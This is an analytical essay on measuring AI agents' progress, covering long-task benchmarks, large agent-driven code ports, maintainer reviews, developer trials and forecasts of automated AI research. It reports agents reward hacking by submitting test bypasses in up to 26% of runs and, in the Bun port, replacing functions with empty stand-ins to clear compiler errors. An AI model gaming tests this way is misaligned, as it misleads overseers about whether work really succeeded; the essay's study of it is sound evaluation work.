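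Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs. The strongest models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which now have successors, so the result describes the agents of mid-2026.

A low score on such long tasks isn't a sign of a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example of METR's curve, an agent with that horizon should pass 26% of 40-hour tasks and 5% of 400-hour tasks. These estimates extend the curve far beyond the tasks METR used to fit it, but the scores on SWE-Marathon are roughly in line with the time-horizon trend.

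To find out why agents failed, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed runs on half of the tasks. It assigned a main cause to 526 failures.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

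Poor self-checking and giving up early, which the paper's summary emphasises, were the main cause of only about one failure in nine, but poor checking contributed to almost all of the failures. In 524 of the 526, better testing by the agent could plausibly have exposed the fault before it submitted its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in 95 failed runs, mostly on web questions. Of these runs, 72% contained evidence against the agent's error, which agents usually ignored.

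The time limits of two to ten hours also lowered the scores, perhaps more than they would have if the agents had known the limits. More time might not have helped many more runs pass, though. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the most tokens passed 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the fewest. This may be because agents use more tokens when they are stuck, as when one made the same tool request 877 times in a row.

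Agents attempted reward hacking in 13.8% of runs, and in 10.2% they submitted work that contained a clear bypass of the tests. GPT-5.5 submitted bypasses in 26% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The benchmark's defences rejected all 132 bypasses that the audit found, though the audit could have missed others that left no trace. Without such defences, GPT-5.5 could have scored up to 26 points higher, enough to hide or imitate a large change in real ability.

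### MirrorCode and FrontierSWE

Two similar benchmarks appeared in April 2026. One of them, Epoch AI's MirrorCode, has 24 tasks in which agents reconstruct a program from scratch. Epoch presented the results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. This claim is compatible with the low scores on SWE-Marathon, since an agent that fails most long tasks can still complete some.

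FrontierSWE, from Proximal Labs, has 17 tasks that involve building software, making it faster or doing research. Agents are told how much time they have, so they can plan for it. According to Desai and colleagues, the developers of both benchmarks documented attempts at reward hacking.

All three benchmarks are too small to measure the pace of improvement precisely. On SWE-Marathon each agent has 100 runs, so a score of 25% has a standard error of at least 4 points, and an 8-point gap between two agents could easily be due to chance. A full round of tests also costs tens of thousands of dollars, so testers are unlikely to repeat it often enough to produce a detailed trend.

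### The Bun port

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) explains how he and a team of agents ported the 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun, which he created, is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, so he would not have attempted it without agents.

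He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. When the files were finished, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' next tasks.

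Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. Early on, agents sharing a folder interfered with each other's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

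The main check was Bun's own test suite, which has about 60,000 tests on Linux and makes over a million comparisons. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On May 14, after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code. He had not skipped or deleted any tests. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

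The tests still missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, and says the team has fixed them all. One broke live reloading for some projects. A line of code both checked a condition and added a file to a list, but Rust removes such checks from release builds, so the file was never added. In July, about 4% of the new code was still in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly.

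The port also needed more work after it passed the tests. The first stable version in Rust came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists several release dates that Sumner announced and missed, and complains of more than 5,000 open proposals for changes. The port may not be the main reason for the delay, because the release also added many features and fixed over 2,900 issues.

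The new version works in practice. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June, which the programmer Simon Willison confirmed by finding the names of Rust files inside his copy. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) reports that by October an outside company, Trigger.dev, offered it for running customers' tasks.

### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent software

GitHub used Copilot to rewrite the scaffold of its Copilot agent in Rust. Stephen Toub, a senior engineer at Microsoft, led the work, which produced over 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he says nobody could have afforded the rewrite before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of Toub's own time. Toub estimates that a whole team would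 once have needed a year or two.

GitHub promoted the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this only narrowly true, because colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other software. The three-week figure therefore excludes some of the human work.

Toub's team replaced one component at a time, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes, and GitHub shipped 135 releases during the migration. Automated tests and human reviewers checked each change, and the frequent releases gave users a chance to find faults before the team had replaced much more.

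No person read all 800,000 lines, and it will take longer than a few months to learn how easily the team can maintain them. In October, running the new software inside another program, which is the fastest way to run it, was still optional.

### What one success can show

A successful port shows that the task had become possible by that date at the latest. By May 2026, one engineer with enough agents could port half a million lines of code in under two weeks. This may have been possible earlier, since Sumner didn't expect it to work when he started.

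One success doesn't show how often such projects work. SWE-Marathon reports all of its runs, but companies have little reason to publish a failed rewrite. Suppose one rewrite in ten succeeds and companies publish only the successes. If attempts rise from 20 to 200 a year, published successes will rise from 2 to 20, even though the agents haven't improved. Engineer's Codex lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and other companies. Better agents probably explain part of this cluster, but an increase in attempts could too.

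The people who report these projects also have a stake in them. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, and GitHub sells Copilot. Their estimates of how long the work would have taken without agents are informed guesses, with no comparison group.

A case study also can't be converted into a time horizon. Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours, which is 150 times the 40-hour week that METR's latest horizons reach. But Sumner divided the port into thousands of small jobs and stepped in when the agents went wrong. METR's agents don't get that kind of help, and METR tries to choose tasks that can't be split up.

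### Why ports flatter agents

In a port, the old program already defines what the new one should do. For a new product, someone has to decide which features it needs and how it should feel to use, often by trial and error, and tests can't fully determine the answers. A port also divides easily into files or components that agents can translate in parallel.

Agents can also use the old program to check the new one. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool that runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. The tool also adds faults to the code on purpose to see whether the tests catch them. Agents can repeat such checks thousands of times without asking anyone, and the checks resemble the programming tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning.

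The check catches only the errors that the tests and inputs expose. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour, and Bun's regressions are examples. Ports are still a favourable kind of work for agents, which could be much less successful at designing new software.

### From case studies to a measure of pace

Repeated ports could still show how fast agents are improving, if people recorded them in the same way. Each port could be compared with the target in a Microsoft job advertisement of one engineer, one month and one million lines of code. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a post that quotes the advertisement, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise a multi-million-line program in months. Whether the two ports meet the target depends on what counts as time spent.

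| Port | Time counted | Lines per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | 11 days, until the tests passed | 1.5 million |
| Bun | 109 days, until the stable release | 150,000 |
| GitHub | 14.5 weeks, the whole project | 240,000 |
| GitHub | 3 weeks, Toub's own time | 1.1 million |

The choice of endpoint changes Bun's figure tenfold, which is more than the difference between the two projects. Lines of code are also a poor measure of size. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a model to translate an agent's 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. The rows above also aren't strictly comparable, because Bun's line count is for the old code and GitHub's is for the new code.

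A better measure would use a fixed definition of completion, for example that the new program passes all of the old tests and a hidden set. Teams would register each port before starting, so that failures count. They would record the hours people spent, the cost of using the AI, and the faults users found in the first three months. Progress would mean fewer human hours for programs of similar difficulty, or larger programs for the same hours.

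Enough ports already exist to make this practical. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced another in October. The ported program checks TypeScript code, and the port passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes moving a Microsoft product from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Repeating the same port with each new model would give the cleanest comparison, but testers would need private programs, or new ones of similar difficulty each time, to avoid leaked solutions.

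## Agents in ordinary work: code review, trials and company records

Agents do well at porting programs because the old program defines what the new one should do. Most programming and research lacks such a reference. Evidence of how agents do on this work comes from code reviews by project maintainers, trials that time people working with AI, and AI companies' records of their own staff's work. Agents generally look less capable in this evidence than on benchmarks, but that doesn't mean they are improving more slowly.

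If agents' time horizon on real work is always a twentieth of their horizon on benchmarks, both horizons double at the same rate, and real work lags by 4.3 doublings, or about 16 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling. If the horizon on real work instead doubles half as often, agents improve more slowly there, and the gap grows from 20-fold to about 200-fold in two years.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

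SWE-bench counts a patch as correct if it passes the tests. In March 2026, METR (2026) checked whether the code's maintainers would accept such patches too. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

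Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the test scores (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, they accepted between a third and a half of those patches.

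Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. The faults tended to become less serious in newer models. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models of the time.

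If anything, the gap widened with newer models, as the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and METR calls this only weak evidence. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

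Two measures can also gain different numbers of percentage points while improving at the same pace. Suppose the odds that maintainers accept a patch are always a third of the odds that it passes the tests. When the test score rises from 25% to 75%, the acceptance rate rises from 10% to 50%. The test score gains 50 points and the acceptance rate only 40, although the odds rise ninefold on both measures.

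The study put agents at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. In the agents' favor, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally expect a patch to include. The patches were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about whole projects.

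Tests that reject correct patches don't seem to change the result. The maintainers looked at 31 patches from 27 tasks where the patches had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but it covered only tasks that its model often failed, where such faults are more likely.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A direct way to measure usefulness is to time people doing their own work with and without AI. METR first did this between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them faster.

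The result applies to the tools of early 2025. The maintainer study makes it less surprising, because the best models then solved 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, and maintainers would have rejected many of those solutions. The result also shows that developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) gave separate results for the returning and new developers in its February update.

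| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models make developers materially faster. One reason for this conclusion is that the raw results probably understate the effect. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

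Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. All nine tasks take 60 hours without AI and 40 with it, a saving of a third. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

This bias probably grows as AI improves, because developers become less willing to work without it. A series of such trials could therefore show no change while the true time saving kept rising. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The time measurements were unreliable too, because some developers worked on other things while an agent was running.

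METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. Participants were randomly assigned to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that further trains an existing model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

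This is a large gain for models released about four months apart, if it holds for other work. But the pilot covers only one task, and the speed of a script is easy to measure automatically. In July, METR (2026) had warned that agents might do well on textbook research problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading developers use.

The 1.8 figure also measures time saved, not how much better the final result was. Optimisation usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If the last few hours bring little gain, a slightly better model can reach the same result hours earlier. The design is still promising for measuring pace, since METR could repeat it with each new model and wouldn't have to ask anyone to work without AI.

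### What AI companies record about their own staff

OpenAI has published detailed records of how often agents succeed at its researchers' tasks. It sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person, and an AI system judges the outcomes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often on those than on the rest, the published success rates are too high.

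OpenAI released newer figures in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the other 75% may be tasks that agents finished with help, although Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes them as failures. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A researcher might step in because the agent made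 a mistake or because the original request left something out.

Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if agents hadn't improved. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If the 25% for serving code was the lowest success rate for any type of work in October, then any mix of types at October's rates would average at least 25%, which is above March's 23%. Researchers could still have picked easier tasks within each type. But OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate.

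Other signs of usefulness don't depend on judging individual tasks. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions after attendance fell. Median daily spending on agents per researcher, at list prices, rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. But spending measures how much people use agents, not how good the agents' work is, and researchers still complained about poor judgement and "AI slop".

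The Rundown AI also reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research work in February and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The share rose very fast, but many tasks may have crossed that threshold at about the same time, so the rise can't be converted into a rate of improvement. The measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

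Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. A single figure can't show how fast that share is falling, and this one doesn't distinguish a brief correction from a day of joint work.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

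The writer Ramez Naam used the OpenAI and Google records to argue that popular charts of AI progress are wrong. He mainly compares 80% horizons, and he converts ECI scores into METR horizons to get a benchmark figure for recent models.

Naam puts the best models' converted horizon at 26.7 hours for September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (an implied 12 minutes or so) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. These lower ratios are a fairer test of the benchmarks, because the higher ones also include the difference between the best available model and the models used in the company records.

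Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. This claim matters more for measuring pace, but it needs a closer look at how the internal horizon is calculated.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. METR's formula requires success rates at two task lengths, and the midpoints of OpenAI's two time bands, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale, can serve as those lengths. The table shows the horizons calculated with separate success-curve slopes for March and October, and with the average of the two slopes used for both. Barry's comparison of curves for METR favoured a slope shared between models, but that was on METR's tasks.

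| Horizon | Slope | March | October | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Separate | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 |
| 50% | Shared | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 |
| 80% | Separate | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 |
| 80% | Shared | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 |

The October 80% horizons of 16 and 28 minutes are close enough to Naam's 12 minutes to support his claim about the level. The growth rates are less clear. The 50% horizon doubles every 3.5 to 5 months, similar to METR's benchmark trend, but the 80% horizon either grows just as fast or hardly grows at all, depending on the slope.

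The 80% figures in the table are also less reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than either time band. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks would allow a better estimate. Without that estimate, the slow growth that Naam finds at 80% isn't good evidence that agents' ability on real work is growing slowly overall.

### Three objections to the comparison

Naam's post lists three objections from critics, one of which is that ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into time horizons. The conversion may well exaggerate the gap, but a large gap remains without it. Recent models reach a working week, or 40 hours, on METR's newest tasks. If that is their 50% horizon, it is 16 to 18 times the October figures in the table.

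Much of this remaining gap could arise because METR's horizons assume a newcomer to the project, while OpenAI's time estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates do assume such a researcher, an 18-fold difference could explain nearly all of the gap at 50%, while a 5-fold difference would leave a factor of three or four. METR's 40 hours is also uncertain, since most human times in the new set are estimates.

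Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason to be careful with ratios of time. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a 12-minute horizon and a 30-minute one represent nearly the same ability, yet the second would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 13. The flat stretch doesn't help explain slow growth, however, because a horizon in that range should rise quickly with even a small improvement.

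Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose records Naam used. METR (2026) provides some evidence of strong recent progress at Anthropic, finding Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. But Anthropic's lead can't explain the 33-fold gap between OpenAI's records and benchmark results for the same models. A lead that large would also put Anthropic about 18 months ahead, at 3.6 months per doubling.

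Anthropic's models seem to have a similar gap between benchmarks and real work. In Hong's test, Fable 5.2 was among the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Data as detailed as OpenAI's would settle this, but Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released any.

The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible for any agent to finish alone. A request may depend on a decision that only the researcher can make, or on a system that the agent can't access. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but in company records these tasks remain and count as failures.

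Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example of METR's curve, its 80% horizon is a fifth of what it would be without the impossible tasks, while its 50% horizon is about two-thirds of what it would be. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, the agent can't have an 80% horizon, however capable it becomes.

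A constant share of impossible tasks changes the level of the horizon but not its growth rate. But if the fitted curve ignores these tasks, the 80% horizon can appear to grow more slowly than it does. As agents approach the maximum possible success rate, their success rates on short and long tasks get closer, so the fitted curve becomes flatter. OpenAI's data show this pattern, with the slope falling from 0.69 in March to 0.46 in October. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the slopes for the remaining tasks would be much closer, at 0.76 and 0.65, and the horizon would double about every 3.5 months.

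There is no direct evidence that the share is near 30%, and it may differ between types of work. The flatter curve could also mean that agents have become better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. That would matter to anyone who wants to delegate work without checking it, and it would support part of Naam's case. The two explanations are hard to separate without knowing why individual tasks failed.

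Naam also compares growth over a short period. At METR's rate, the horizon would double only about once between June and October, so a change in the tasks or models researchers used could hide much of the growth. During that time, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and moved work with its newest model, Astra, to more secure systems, so researchers may not always have had its best model.

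Uncertainty about task lengths probably affects the growth rate less than the level, as ErnestScribbler found with METR's data. OpenAI's records also have a problem that METR's fixed tasks avoid, which is that researchers choose different work each month. OpenAI could reduce this problem by saving a sample of real requests, with the files as they were at the time, and giving the same sample to each new model.

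## Extending the trend into forecasts

Forecasters turn a time horizon into a date by assuming it will keep doubling at a known rate. The date depends on the starting horizon, the rate, the shape of the curve and what the target horizon means for real work. Since 2025, forecasts that extended METR's trend have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

### The basic calculation

date = start date + doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

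Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in 490 days, in June 2027. The table also shows the dates for METR's latest doubling time (3.6 months), its original one (seven months, or 212 days), and both ends of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon.

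| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | 3.6 months each | 129 days each | 212 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | August 2027 | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | July 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

With a 12-hour starting horizon, the choice of rate moves the date by 13 months. At 129 days per doubling, the choice of starting horizon moves it by 15 months, so the starting horizon matters as much as the rate. The rate matters more for more distant targets. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the three rates give dates from April 2028 to May 2030, a range of about 25 months, while the choice of starting horizon still moves the date by 15 months.

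The 129-day figure comes from *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026). The paper nevertheless forecasts a one-month horizon in September 2027, three months later than the date in the table, because it extends a line fitted to all frontier models since 2023, and Opus 4.6 lies above that line. The September date corresponds to a starting horizon of about 7 hours. The forecast's interval, April 2027 to February 2028, includes uncertainty from the choice of models but not from METR's tasks.

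METR's November results provide a newer starting point for the forecast. Faisal puts the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at about a working week. Starting from 40 hours in September, a working month is 2.1 doublings away. The trend would reach it in April 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, in June 2027 if it doubles every 129 days, and in November 2027 if it doubles every 212 days. The new figure also makes 66 hours in February look unlikely. But it is rough, and if the horizon is actually 20 hours, the date at 129 days per doubling moves from June to October 2027.

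### Which curve to extend

The formula assumes exponential growth, but some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last. They argue that an agent has to get better at planning and recovering from mistakes to go from one-hour to two-hour tasks, but needs few new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks. METR thinks there is a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Cotra suggests on Planned Obsolescence that the faster doubling could begin around now, as agents reach projects long enough to split into parts.

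The next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 with a doubling time of 129 days, then changes each later doubling time by a hypothetical 10%.

| Each doubling takes | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| The same time | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 10% more time than the last | August 2027 | September 2029 |

The choice of curve hardly changes the forecast date for a horizon of one working month, but it moves the date for one working year by 20 months. In the first row, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into 1,290 days, so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029.

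An S-shaped curve grows exponentially at first, then flattens towards a ceiling. A simple version is:

horizon = x ÷ (1 + x ÷ ceiling)

Here x is the horizon that pure exponential growth would give. While x is small compared with the ceiling, the formula divides x by a number close to 1, so the ceiling barely changes the result.

| Exponential (hours) | Ceiling of 2,000 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours |
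|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.9 | 11.3 |
| 40 | 39 | 33 |
| 167 | 154 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 167 |

At 12 hours, the two S-curves differ by 5%, while the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. Fitting such a curve to early data would therefore give a ceiling that depends mostly on measurement error.

Forecasters who expect growth to slow need a reason beyond the past trend. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing power. At the start of 2026, it put growth at about tenfold a year. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to that rate, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by November.

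### The AI Futures Model

A trend line can't show what happens if spending changes or AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models both factors directly. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then the rest of AI research during 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the group's newer model.

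The model takes the growth of computing power and human research staff as inputs. It multiplies computing power by the efficiency of AI software to get "effective compute". As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding at AI companies. This speeds up research and makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute further. Later, AI also chooses what to research better than people do.

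The model produces dates for several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute this requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the growth in horizons will be. The assumption about growth may matter most. According to METR, changing the parameter that controls it could by itself move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049.

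An earlier revision shows how much forecasts depend on such judgements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required, from three years to one, because he was impressed by Opus 4.6.

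With the same settings, the basic formula gives a later date, autumn 2029. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so reaching a working year would take about 11 doublings at four months each. Faster-than-exponential growth and feedback from automated research presumably account for most of the difference of more than a year between the two dates, but the horizon data provide little evidence for or against either.

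In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. It prefers the second, which projects that speed-up forward until it reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), doesn't use time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its central equation is:

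research speed = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when f is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as many people. Faster research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and therefore f. But each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find.

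Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. He also assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. He calls these values educated guesses. In the median run, AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks in 2032.

A calculation without any feedback gives a similar date. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, raising f from 37.5% to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), this takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full model reaches 99% about a year later, because its feedback doesn't quite make up for the slower growth in staff and computing power after 2029 and for improvements becoming harder to find.

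The date depends most on the assumptions about how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate further tasks. Kwa finds that both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. He deliberately leaves out faster-than-exponential growth. He couldn't test the model against the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

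METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a first test of both models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The estimate fits Kwa's model even less well. With α at its middle value of about 0.21, a 1.7-fold speed-up would mean that AI can already do 92% of research tasks. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of model training. Either METR's estimate is too high, or AI speeds up research in ways that Kwa's equation leaves out.

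Lifland and colleagues accepted METR's estimate and moved their forecasts forward. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with this level of AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Keeping only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a date of February 2027. This date deserves less weight than the others. Those runs were very unlikely under the model, so they combine extreme settings, and selecting among runs would not correct any error in the model's structure. The speed-up also comes from a single company, and METR's estimate for that company had a wide range.

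### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts that extend the long-run trend have given dates that look too late. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. That could still turn out right, but only if the doubling time lengthens to at least a year, starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026.

Malo and colleagues tested how well the trend forecasts by fitting it only to frontier models released before February 2025. All eight later frontier models had longer time horizons than this trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6, or almost two doublings. These misses are closer to one error than to eight separate ones, because a single change of pace would put every later model above the line.

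Forecasts for the end of 2026 were also low. In a small poll in late 2025, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the best horizon would pass 16 hours by then and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. This implies a median of about 22 hours. If the reported horizon of a working week is right, the best models have already passed both thresholds.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Opus 4.5's five hours and applied the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, then raised that figure only slightly because recent growth might have been faster. A doubling time of 129 days from the same starting point would have given about 43 hours.

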